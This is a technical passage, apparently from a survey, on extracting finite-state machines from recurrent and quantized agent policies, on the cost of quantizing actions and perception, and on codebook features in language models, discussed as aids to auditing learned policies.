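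Koul and colleagues first tested the procedure on three artificial tasks for which they knew the minimal machine. The best policy needed only the current observation in one task, only an internal count of steps in another, and both in the third. With four layer sizes for each task, they recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the twelfth, the quantized policy was 98% accurate, and its minimized machine had 50 states where 10 would have been enough. They also tested a network that had to recognize strings containing an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. At 96% accuracy, its machine had 115 states. With a larger memory layer, accuracy was 100% and the machine had the correct four states. A few wrong transitions can therefore make a machine many times larger, so an unexpectedly large machine may be a sign of poor quantization rather than a complicated policy.

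### The Atari machines

Nobody knew in advance what the machines for the six Atari games should look like. The ranges below cover four combinations of layer sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States after minimizing | Observation symbols after minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
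| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine plays a perfect game with 3 states, one for each action, and 10 observation symbols. Each symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state is, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines each have only one observation symbol, so nothing on the screen affects their actions. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent carries out an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, a pattern people would not easily notice by watching it play.

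Quantization lowered the policies' scores by 45% to 51% in Breakout and by 21% to 43% in Space Invaders. The researchers traced the losses to rare parts of the games that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the quantized policy didn't press it and waited until the game timed out.

The autoencoder's training error is an average over all frames, so a moment that occurs once in a game contributes almost nothing to it. Adding units didn't reliably help either. Breakout did best with the smallest layers, and Space Invaders with the largest. This case shows that a quantized policy can handle nearly every frame correctly and still lose an essential action. An auditor who reads only the quantized machine would not learn that the original agent could get past the first board.

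For Atari, Koul and colleagues report scores but not how often the original and quantized policies chose the same action, so the equal scores don't establish that the quantized agents were faithful copies. The researchers also tried to skip the first stage and train quantized Atari policies from scratch, but none performed well.

### What minimization hides

Two of the three researchers later revised their approach. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, by Danesh, Koul, Fern and Khorram, reports that minimal machines were very hard to interpret in any depth. Minimization preserves the machine's logic without regard to what the states mean, so it can group situations that a person would keep separate. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, four frames that led out of the same state in the minimal machine showed the start of the game, a quiet moment in the middle,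 a ghost right next to the player, and a nearly empty board at the end.

They therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace each long series of states that has no branches with a single arrow, and merge multiple arrows between the same two states. They also unroll loops that the policy runs through only once, and mark off the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only 5 decision points.

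#### Does the decision matter?

To find what drives a decision, the method compares two frames that lead down different branches and divides the whole difference between their codes among the pixels. In the Pong machine discussed most closely, one decision point remained, which the policy reached once per round. The map of each pixel's share highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, and a viewer would probably think that the agent was tracking the ball.

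The two frames were almost identical, though. The ball starts each round from one of two slightly different positions, depending on whether the round is odd or even, and this difference determined the branch. To test whether the choice mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and reran the game with the policy taking the most common branch instead. If the score didn't fall by more than a set amount, they made the removal permanent. In Pong, they could remove every branch but one without losing a point.

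They compare such a policy to a driver who knows two equally good routes to a shop and chooses between them by whether the temperature is odd or even. The observation affects the route, but the driver could ignore it and do just as well.

The table gives results for the smaller layer sizes that they tried.

| Task | States in full machine | Decision points in full machine | Decision points after pruning | Decision points in minimal machine |
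|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |

All seven Atari policies could be reduced to fixed sequences of actions with no loss of score. The same was true of agents trained by a newer method, R2D2, although some scored much higher, with over 50,000 in Space Invaders compared with 1,820 for the older agent. Attention maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, had led people to expect that these agents relied on what they saw. Such a map can correctly identify these pixels and still mislead people about the agent's strategy.

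Minimization can create the appearance of decisions, as it did in Boxing. Koul and colleagues studied the minimal machine for their own Boxing agent and concluded that it used both memory and observations. In the later study, the full Boxing machine had no decision points, but minimizing it produced a machine with 19 states, all of them decision points.

#### How far the finding reaches

The Atari games in both studies were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game, and any successful run could be replayed as a fixed sequence of actions. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a network won't necessarily learn such a sequence. Before pruning, most of their machines did branch on observations. They found that the branches were unnecessary in those exact games. A fixed sequence would presumably fail if the ball started somewhere new.

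The decisions served a purpose in the control tasks, which have some randomness. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, pruning left two decision points. The agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a clear threshold, then pushes right until the velocity and angle trigger a change. People can understand this policy and predict what it will do.

The machine extracted for LunarLander, a task of landing a spacecraft with three engines, still had 1,387 states and 184 decision points after pruning. The researchers could explain individual decisions, such as which engine the policy fires first to steady the spacecraft, but found it hard to describe the whole policy concisely. In randomized versions of Atari games, separate plays passed through largely different states. The researchers suggest that their quantization or analysis may be inadequate, or that the networks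 may store many fixed patterns and follow the closest match. In the second case, there is no short machine for a better extraction method to find.

### The empty cells

The full Pong machine has 383 states and 369 observation symbols, so its table has 141,327 cells. If the policy passes through its states in a fixed order, each row may have only one entry, and the runs could fill as little as 0.3% of the table. An empty cell means only that the state and observation didn't occur together in the runs. The pair may be impossible in the game, it may be rare, or it may arise as soon as conditions change, and the table doesn't show which.

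The network computes a next state for any pair of memory state and observation, including pairs that never occurred in the recorded runs. That next state may not be in the table. Recording more runs fills more cells, but it doesn't show what the network would do with pairs that still haven't occurred.

Minimization can hide the gaps in the transition table. For example, a policy that repeats the four steps up, up, down, down passes through states $s_1$ to $s_4$ and sees a different frame in each, so the runs fill 4 of the 16 cells.

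| State (action) | $o_1$ | $o_2$ | $o_3$ | $o_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (up) | $s_2$ | | | |
| $s_2$ (up) | | $s_3$ | | |
| $s_3$ (down) | | | $s_4$ | |
| $s_4$ (down) | | | | $s_1$ |

If a minimizer may treat empty cells as free to take any value, it can merge $s_1$ with $s_2$ and $s_3$ with $s_4$, because none of their entries conflict. It can then merge $o_1$ with $o_4$, which both lead to "up", and $o_2$ with $o_3$, which both lead to "down":

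| State | $o_1$ or $o_4$ | $o_2$ or $o_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up | up | down |
| Down | up | down |

The small table has no gaps, and it seems to describe a memoryless policy that goes up on one kind of frame and down on the other. That policy fits every recorded step, but so does one that ignores the frames and repeats a fixed sequence of actions. The merged table also implies that the agent would go down if it saw $o_2$ while in $s_4$, although no recorded step shows this.

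This may explain why Koul and colleagues found a Pong policy that seemed to need no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found one that could play without the screen. In a repeated game, each frame identifies the current moment, and so does each memory state, so a policy can use either to track time. Both studies cite Paull and Unger's (1959) minimization algorithm, which is designed for machines with unspecified entries.

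The LunarLander results also hint that filling cells in this way can do harm. The two full machines scored 180.4 and 204.9, but their minimal versions scored 165 and 147. Merging equivalent states should leave the score unchanged apart from chance. A likely reason for the drop is that new landings reached pairs that the original runs had not reached, though random variation between landings could account for some of it.

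For an audit, it would be safer to leave the cells empty and monitor them. If the driver enters a combination of memory and observation that never occurred in testing, the system can record it and alert someone. This check is simple with the full machine, but the minimal machine may no longer show which combinations were new.

### Extraction since 2025

Recent work merges states more rigorously and, for some small systems, removes the problem of empty cells. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a network that reads a stream of binary digits. It assigns a state to the network's internal vector after each possible sequence, and treats two states as the same when the network sends both to the same vector for every possible next symbol. Each merge is therefore based on how the network responds to all possible next symbols, not just those that followed in a recorded run. Testing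 every next symbol is easy when the input is only zeros and ones, but not when it consists of camera images.

#### Asking the network about every pair

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system for planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Lexpop trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, then trains a second network to imitate it with a fixed number of memory states, often three. It then fills in a complete table by running the second network once for every combination of memory state and observation and recording the probabilities of each action and each next memory state.

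The Lexpop paper argues that Koul and colleagues' version has three weaknesses, which its second network is designed to fix. Rounding each unit separately makes the number of possible memory states grow exponentially with the number of units, memory updates can't be random, and the straight-through gradient is biased. Lexpop's network instead picks directly from a short list of memory states. During training, it uses a softened version of that choice, which has a proper gradient and becomes sharper over time.

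The finished controller replaces the neural policy. Because the researchers have a complete mathematical model of each environment, a program can calculate the controller's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from test runs. On a drone problem with 520,000 environment states, the three-state controller reached its goal with a probability of 0.58, compared with an estimated 0.61 for the neural policy. The losses in performance were also small on six other problems.

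The losses were larger when a single controller had to handle a family of environments and the researchers judged it by the one where it did worst. In one such problem, the gap between the controller and the neural policy widened as the neural policy improved. The same imitating network matched the neural policy when its memory could take continuous values, so the limit on memory caused the gap.

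A controller with three memory states isn't necessarily readable, because its table has a cell for every pair of memory state and observation. The maze problem has 22 observations and so 66 cells, which a person could go through in an afternoon. A pursuit problem has about 158,000 observations and so about 474,000 cells. The exact calculation still works there, but it gives a guarantee about the total reward without explaining what the controller does. Every cell now has an entry, but many entries come from a network that was not trained on that pair, so the controller's action there is known but may not be sensible.

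#### Machines for robots

Steering a car or moving a robot arm takes continuous actions, which a Moore machine with one fixed action per state would handle crudely. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, combine a finite-state machine with a neural network that makes fine adjustments. Their method, ENAP, clusters encoded camera images into symbols and groups similar histories into task phases such as reaching, grasping and aligning. The result is a Mealy machine, in which the action depends on both the state and the current observation symbol. Each transition stores the average movement from the demonstrations that passed through it.

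To decide which states and transitions exist, Pan and colleagues adapt L*, a classical algorithm that learns a finite-state machine by querying the result of any input sequence. A fixed set of demonstrations doesn't contain the results of most sequences, and they acknowledge that many combinations of state and symbol never occur in it. Their version looks up only the transitions that do occur, so its table has empty cells, as the Atari tables do.

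ENAP can also start from a large pretrained robot model. Using the internal representations of FLOWER, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, it completed all five stages of one simulated task in 96.8% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER itself. On a harder task, the figures were 28.2% and 15.9%, so adding a finite-state machine doesn't have to make a policy worse. ENAP also used fewer parameters, 571 million compared with FLOWER's 947 million.

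Information from the image can affect the robot's action without passing through the finite-state machine. At each step, the final action is the stored movement plus a correction from the neural network, which receives the encoded image directly. The formula does not limit the size of the correction. When the robot picks up a Lego brick that might be in either of two places, the machine shows a branch, but the network's correction moves the arm towards one of them. The next image then determines which branch the machine records.

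An auditor could read the machine as a fair summary of the task's phases, including a loop that returns the robot to an earlier phase after a failed insertion. To know whether the machine accounts for the actions, the auditor would have to measure how large the corrections are. In a peg-insertion test, the most successful policy's stored movements matched the expert's rather loosely. Pan and colleagues see this as a good sign, because the machine has captured a general intention without copying individual demonstrations. It also means that more of the movement came from the corrections, which nobody can read.

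#### Proving that the table is right

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) came closest to certainty, on tasks with exact symbols. Its controllers move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They learn arithmetic from recordings of what an expert program reads, writes and does next, which omit the program's internal states. After training on numbers of at most three digits, the best controllers added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, which took about 50 million consecutive correct steps in the longest test.

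To extract a machine, the researchers record the network's internal vectors during many runs and merge vectors within a small distance of each other into one state. If the resulting machine is inconsistent, they halve the distance and start again. Transitions that never occurred stay undefined, as in the earlier methods.

They also show that passing tests can't prove a controller correct. They constructed false controllers for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce every expert recording up to the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. These need 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, hardly more than the 11 and 32 of the correct programs. They also prove that no general algorithm can take two controllers of this kind and compute an input length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all longer inputs.

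So Papazov and colleagues used a separate proof for each machine. Each proof matches the extracted states to phases of the expert program, shows that every permitted step gives the same action and preserves the match, and establishes that these phases cover every valid input. The undefined transitions therefore don't matter, because no valid input can reach them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, the researchers verified them, and programs check the finite parts. Two of the eight machines can simulate any program for a simple kind of computer, on inputs of any length.

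The proofs apply to the extracted machines, and extending them to the neural networks requires a further assumption. For machines extracted by distance, the assumption is that no future run will leave the extracted graph. In the plotted example, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. An auditor can avoid the assumption by deploying the extracted machine instead of the network.

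The proofs also rely on an exact list of valid inputs and a correct program to compare the machine with. An auditor of the racing car has neither, because nobody can list every image the camera might produce or write down the correct steering for each.

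## How much performance does quantization cost?

In the Atari experiments, quantization did not reduce the Pong agent's score, but it cut the Breakout agent's score by about half. Score is only one measure of the loss, and a policy that looks intact by one measure can look badly damaged by another.

| Measure | What it compares | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The latent vector and the vector that replaces it | A small change in a number that decides the action |
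| Agreement on actions | The original and quantized policies' actions in the same situation | A single wrong action with serious consequences |
| Average reward | Scores over many runs | Rare disasters, or a different way of earning the same score |
| Worst-case behaviour | The most harmful outcomes in any situation the agent might meet | Little, but ordinary tests can't rule out a worse case |

Suppose the racing car's latent vector has 100 numbers, and the code that replaces it matches 99 of them exactly and is off by 0.5 on the last. The mean squared error is only 0.0025. But if the last number indicates an obstacle and has a weight of 4 on the steering, the steering total changes by 2. It could go from -1 to 1, which would change the steering value after tanh from -0.76 to 0.76. With a weight of 0.01, the same error would change the total by 0.005, which is too little to notice.

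If such a frame comes up once in fifty laps, the two drivers agree on almost every action. Even if the car earns nothing on that lap, the average reward falls by only about 2%, but the worst case is still a crash.

### What reconstruction error fails to predict

Many robot policies predict their actions as codes. An action tokenizer has an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder, and learns to compress short stretches of recorded movement into a few codes. The policy then learns to predict these codes from what the robot observes, and the decoder turns the predicted codes back into movement.

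*CAP* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained four tokenizers for a real robot that had to hang up a cup and stack a cube. Each tokenizer described eight steps of movement with eight codes, each one of 128. The standard policy treats the codes as unrelated labels. CAP instead compares the policy's output with the code vectors and favours the nearest ones, much as a prototype policy compares a state with its examples. The success rates below are averages over the two tasks, with 30 trials each.

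| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Success, standard policy | Success, CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual codes, shared codebook | 2.77 | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Residual codes, separate codebooks | 2.04 | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| Fixed grid, shared settings | 2.18 | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Fixed grid, separate settings | 2.28 | 11.7% | 65.0% |

(With residual codes, each code describes what the previous ones left over. A fixed grid rounds each number to preset values.)

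The tokenizer with the lowest reconstruction error produced the worst policies of both kinds. Switching to CAP greatly raised success without changing the tokenizer, so reconstruction error can't explain the improvement. Still, a large reconstruction error suggests that the policy will perform poorly. In *TOAST* (2026), a tokenizer trained only on recordings from another data set reconstructed the test movements poorly, and the resulting policy never succeeded.

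Accuracy in predicting codes was no better a guide. In simulation, the most accurate policy was also the most successful for only three of eight tokenizers. Accuracy counts every wrong code equally, though one might move the arm slightly off course and another might send it in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues forced the policies to choose wrong codes, CAP's movements stayed closer to the correct ones for six of the eight tokenizers. When they shuffled which code vector belonged to which label before training, success was 64 to 70 percentage points lower than with ordinary CAP, so the distances between codes evidently carried useful information about the movements.

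### How errors compound

Quantizing a trained policy is a form of imitation, with the original policy as the expert. Suppose the quantized policy has a 0.001 chance of choosing a different action at each step, independently. The chance of at least one deviation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over 10,000 steps, a deviation is almost certain.

To see how much this could cost, suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the driver earns nothing more after its first deviation. Let $H$ be the horizon (the number of steps) and $\varepsilon$ the chance of deviating at each step. A first deviation at step $t$ loses at most the $H - t + 1$ points that remain. Its probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so

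$$J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi$ is the original policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is the quantized one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 5 of 100 possible points for a 100-step task, but about 500 of 1,000 for a 1,000-step task. A horizon ten times as long makes the possible loss a hundred times as large. If only the average deviation rate is known, the deviations might all be concentrated near the start, and the bound rises to $\varepsilon H^2$.

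*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) states a version for tasks without a fixed end, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less:

$$\left|V^{\hat{\pi}} - V^{\pi}\right| \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\left[D_{\text{TV}}(\hat{\pi}(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|s))\right]$$

Here $V$ is the total discounted reward, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to about 100 steps.

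Both bounds assume that rewards are limited and add up over time. They also measure disagreement only in situations that the original policy visits, although the quantized policy may reach others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that the square arises partly because the total available reward grows with the horizon. If a task instead awards a single point for success, the same argument gives a bound that grows only in proportion to the horizon.

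*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) also gives an example in which the loss is that large. Many agents can recover, however. One prototype agent copied a Pong player about 88% of the time. If its disagreements were independent, it had less than a 0.2% chance of matching the player for 50 steps in a row. It still earned slightly more reward than the player, so most of its deviations must have been harmless.

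#### When every action is slightly off

Rounding changes nearly every continuous action a little, so counting disagreements would give a rate close to 100%. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, therefore measure the average distance $\varepsilon_q$ between an action and its rounded version. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that with high probability

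$$J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2 \varepsilon_q$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. More demonstrations reduce the part with $n$ but do nothing about rounding.

The result requires stable dynamics, meaning that the effect of a wrong action fades exponentially. If the effect halves at every step, an initial error of 0.01 adds up to at most 0.02. If the error instead grew by 10% per step, it would exceed 100 after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that losses can grow exponentially with the horizon when the dynamics may be unstable.

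The policies must also be smooth, so that they give similar action probabilities in similar states. Learned codebooks can break this condition. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which a learned quantizer has a tiny average error on the expert's actions, yet the policy loses a fixed share of the reward at every step. The quantizer is accurate in states the expert visits, but a small deviation leads to states where its rounding error is large. Binning, which divides each action's range into equal intervals, avoids this problem by limiting the rounding error for every action. An auditor should therefore ask for the largest rounding error as well as the average.

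Learned codes seem to do better on benchmarks. *ActionCodec* (2026) reports 89.5% success for its learned tokenizer after 5,000 training steps, compared with 38.6% for the runner-up and less for binning. These averages are consistent with the theorem, which concerns how badly a learned quantizer can do outside the situations it was trained on.

### How much information fits into a code

Choosing one code out of 10,000 conveys at most $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. A latent vector of 128 numbers stored at 4 bits each can hold 512 bits, about 39 times as many. Doubling the codebook adds only one bit, so a single codebook would need $2^{512}$ entries to match the vector. Using several codes at once is far more efficient, since 39 choices from the same list of 10,000 can convey about 518 bits.

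These numbers are capacities, and a policy may need much less. Choosing between turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking takes only 2 bits. A 13.3-bit code can easily hold that decision, but it can hold very little of everything else in the image that might matter later.

Shiba (2026) argues in *The Compression Gap* that limited capacity restricts how well robot policies perform. The study's tokenizer, OAT, describes 32 steps of a robot arm's movement with eight codes from a list of 1,000, or about 80 bits. Each step has seven numbers, so this is about 0.36 bits per number. Shiba compared OAT with Diffusion Policy, which produces continuous actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Both used the same series of image encoders on ten simulated tasks.

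| Image encoder | Diffusion Policy | OAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.4% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| DINOv2 | 63.8% | 51.0% |

The codes scored clearly higher with the weakest encoder and clearly lower with the two strongest. Shiba's explanation is that the codebook can't pass on the better visual information. But a capacity limit would keep OAT's score flat, and it fell by 13 percentage points between SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The gain from a better encoder also didn't rise steadily with codebook size. Replacing ResNet-18 with SigLIP added 3.6 points with 1,000 codes, 15.2 with 1,920 and 4.0 with 4,375. Shiba reports the best score reached during each training run and leaves tests with multiple random seeds to future work, so some of these differences may be noise.

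The CAP experiments also suggest that tokenizer capacity is often not the main problem. On a related set of 40 simulated tasks, one tokenizer with a capacity of 56 bits per stretch of movement reached 51.4% success with a standard policy of matching structure, and the same tokenizer reached 74.2% with CAP.

### Discrete codes for what the agent perceives

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, which they can use to plan or practise. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) compared two versions of a world model, one with discrete internal variables, which each take one of a fixed set of values, and one with continuous Gaussian variables. The discrete version scored substantially higher in many of the Atari games, though the comparison used only two training runs per game.

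*Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, White and Machado, 2023) studies why discreteness might help by training agents to navigate small grid worlds. The agents saw images of the grid, and the walls and objects moved to new positions every 40,000 or 100,000 steps. The discrete agent represented each image with 36 codes from a list of 256, or 288 bits in total. The table gives the average reward per layout.

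| Representation | Crossing a wall | Finding a key and opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only through the reward | 28 | 14 |
| Continuous, dense | 382 | 866 |
| Continuous, sparse | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete codes | 674 | 1,324 |

The agents in the last three rows learned a representation of the images before they started learning to act. Without this pretraining, the discrete agent did worst of the three because its codes took longer to learn. In a separate test with world models, discrete codes made predictions more accurate only when the model was small. All the representations worked about equally well once the models were large enough.

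The advantage also came more from the form of the codes than from discreteness itself. Meyer and colleagues trained one world model on the selected code vectors and another on a one-hot version, which represents each selected code as a list of zeros with a single 1. Both versions contain the same information, but the one-hot model predicted far better. One-hot codes may not help everywhere, since models using them did poorly in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025), which used a fixed codebook for simulated robots.

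The grid-world agent lost little performance from quantizing its observations because it used 36 codes at once. That also makes the observations hard to audit, since 256 codes in 36 positions allow about 10^87 combinations. A policy limited to one code per image would be far easier to read, but these experiments don't show how much reward it would lose.

### Codebooks for actions

*Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents VQ-BeT, a robot policy whose codebooks are small enough to list. It selects one code for the rough movement and another to refine it, each from a codebook of 8 to 16 entries. The table compares VQ-BeT with the better of two continuous diffusion policies on each task.

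| Task (best possible score) | Code combinations | VQ-BeT | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block (1) | 256 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The same, from images (1) | 256 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Kitchen tasks (4) | 256 | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| The same, from images (4) | 256 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Walk to four corners (4) | 100 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Move two blocks with a UR3 arm (2) | 256 | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| Push two blocks into squares (2) | 64 | 1.79 | 1.93 |

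VQ-BeT scored higher on five of the seven tasks, sometimes by very little. It also took about 15 milliseconds per action in the kitchen simulation, compared with about 100 for diffusion. On a real robot, it completed 19 of 30 two-part tasks, and diffusion completed 11. With 100 code combinations, its planned path in a test on recorded car journeys was on average 0.73 metres from the path actually driven, compared with 0.96 for a diffusion model.

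Like ENAP, VQ-BeT adds a continuous correction to the stored movement, so an auditor who reads the codes sees only part of what the robot does. Lee and colleagues found this correction quite important for performance, so these scores aren't evidence that 256 movements alone are enough for the kitchen tasks.

They also tested a larger codebook, with 65,536 combinations instead of 256, on a version of the kitchen task with specified goals. The policy's accuracy in predicting the full code fell to 8% of its former level, but its score fell only from 3.78 to 3.61. Accuracy for the rough movement stayed at 80% of its former level, which was apparently enough. Full-code accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well this policy performed.

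### Why action codes cost less and reveal less

A codebook for actions has much less to compress than one for images, since the racing car's action has three numbers and its camera image has 27,648. The policy also chooses an action code at the end of its computation, so it can use the whole image. If the choice is slightly wrong, the next image shows the result and the policy can correct the error.

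A codebook for perception may omit a small obstacle before the policy chooses an action. Quantizing memory is harder still, because each rounded memory is used to compute the next, so an error can persist for many steps. The Atari agents that lost much of their score in Breakout and Space Invaders had quantized both perception and memory, without a continuous correction. Codebooks inside language models also quantize intermediate states, so they face a similar risk.

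Action codes describe only what the agent is about to do, which is why they reduce performance little and also why they are less useful for an audit. An observer will soon see the action anyway, and the code leaves out the reason for it. Two frames could both produce the code for a left turn, one because of a bend and the other because the steering gauge already pointed left. A perception code groups situations before the decision, so an auditor can at least check which differences the policy ignores.

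Action codes have one advantage for monitoring. The policy gives each available code a probability, so an auditor can see the alternatives before the agent moves, as with ProtoSAC. An auditor can see the planned movement without codes, since continuous policies such as Diffusion Policy also predict many steps ahead.

### Does the decoder read a code as the encoder meant it?

Even a policy that uses its whole codebook evenly may not use it as an auditor expects. Suppose the encoder assigns three codes to three kinds of road, each a third of the time, and two driving networks respond to them differently:

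| Code | Frames that the encoder assigns to it | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left-hand bends | Treats as left-hand bend | Treats as straight |
| 2 | Straight road | Treats as straight | Treats as right-hand bend |
| 3 | Right-hand bends | Treats as right-hand bend | Treats as left-hand bend |

The usual statistics are identical for both networks. All three codes are active, and their entropy, which measures how evenly they are used, is at its maximum of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The mutual information between the encoder's label and the network's reading is also 1.58 bits, because each determines the other exactly. Yet the second network misreads every code, while the first reads them all as intended. *Lost and Found in Translation* (Hayashi, 2026) proves that such pairs exist for any codebook with at least two codes, so no combination of these statistics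 can detect the problem.

Hayashi's remedy is to label each latent vector twice, once by the encoder's rule and once by how the decoder responds. Over many vectors, this gives a table of how often vectors with encoder label $i$ have decoder label $j$. Codebook agreement is the share of vectors on the diagonal, where the two labels match. Agreement alone can also mislead, because it reaches 100% if both sides always use the same single code. Hayashi therefore recommends reporting it with the full table and the usage statistics.

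The tests used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each input as a small cloud of possible latent vectors. On images of handwritten digits, both sides used all ten codes fairly evenly, but agreement at the centres of the clouds was only about 75%. On a simple set of points in two crescents, agreement was 99% at the centres but 52% for vectors drawn from the whole clouds, so checking only the centres would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

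Hayashi also derives a limit on disagreement from the VAE's variational gap, which measures how far the encoder's clouds are from the ones the decoder implies. The limit held in all 20 exact tests on small data sets. On full-size digit images, however, it was about 160 times larger than the disagreement itself, too loose to be of much use as an estimate.

An autoencoder with a real codebook agreed on all 10,000 test images, as expected, because its decoder receives the selected code vector itself. A codebook policy trained as one system should have the same protection. The risk is greater if developers retrain the codebook without retraining the driving network, or if they sort continuous latent vectors into groups afterwards and treat the groups as codes.

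Hayashi tested no agents, and agreement between two parts of a network doesn't establish that either part uses a code as a person would. If an auditor has named code 17 "left-hand bend" after looking at its frames, the name describes only which frames the encoder assigns to that code. To find out how the policy uses the code, the auditor would have to replace the driving network's normal input code with code 17 and see whether the car turns left.

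## Do codebooks make a language model's hidden states readable?

In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman put codebooks into every layer of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and retrained the networks to work with them. They then tested the codes by swapping them. Their largest model, with 410 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, but its hidden states carry far more varied information than those of a Pong-playing network.

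### Where the codes go

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its feedforward block processes each token's vector separately. Tamkin and colleagues quantize the output of the attention heads, the feedforward blocks, or both before adding it to the residual stream. Every attention head has its own codebook, usually with 10,000 codes.

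Where van den Oord and colleagues pick the one code at the smallest distance, this method adds up the $k$ codes that point in the most similar directions. For a vector $a$ and a code $c_i$, the cosine similarity and the quantized output are

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}, \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ codes with the highest similarity. Suppose $a = (3, 4)$, $k = 2$, and the codes are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The similarities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.14, so the output is $(1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2)$. The vector $(6, 8)$ points the same way and is twice as long, but it gives exactly the same output. Each code is either on or off, and the strength of the original vector disappears.

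Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. If every attention head has a codebook, a token's vector receives information from other tokens only as codes. The feedforward blocks still add continuous vectors unless they have codebooks too. In the two language models that Tamkin and colleagues studied most closely, only the attention heads had codebooks, so part of each hidden state stayed as hard to read as before.

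Training starts from a finished language model and adjusts all of it. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}(\hat{a}, \text{sg}[a])$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second, with $\lambda = 1$, is the codebook loss, which here also keeps the codes from growing ever longer, since cosine similarity ignores length. The researchers left out a commitment loss because they found that letting such a term change the rest of the network damaged its abilities.

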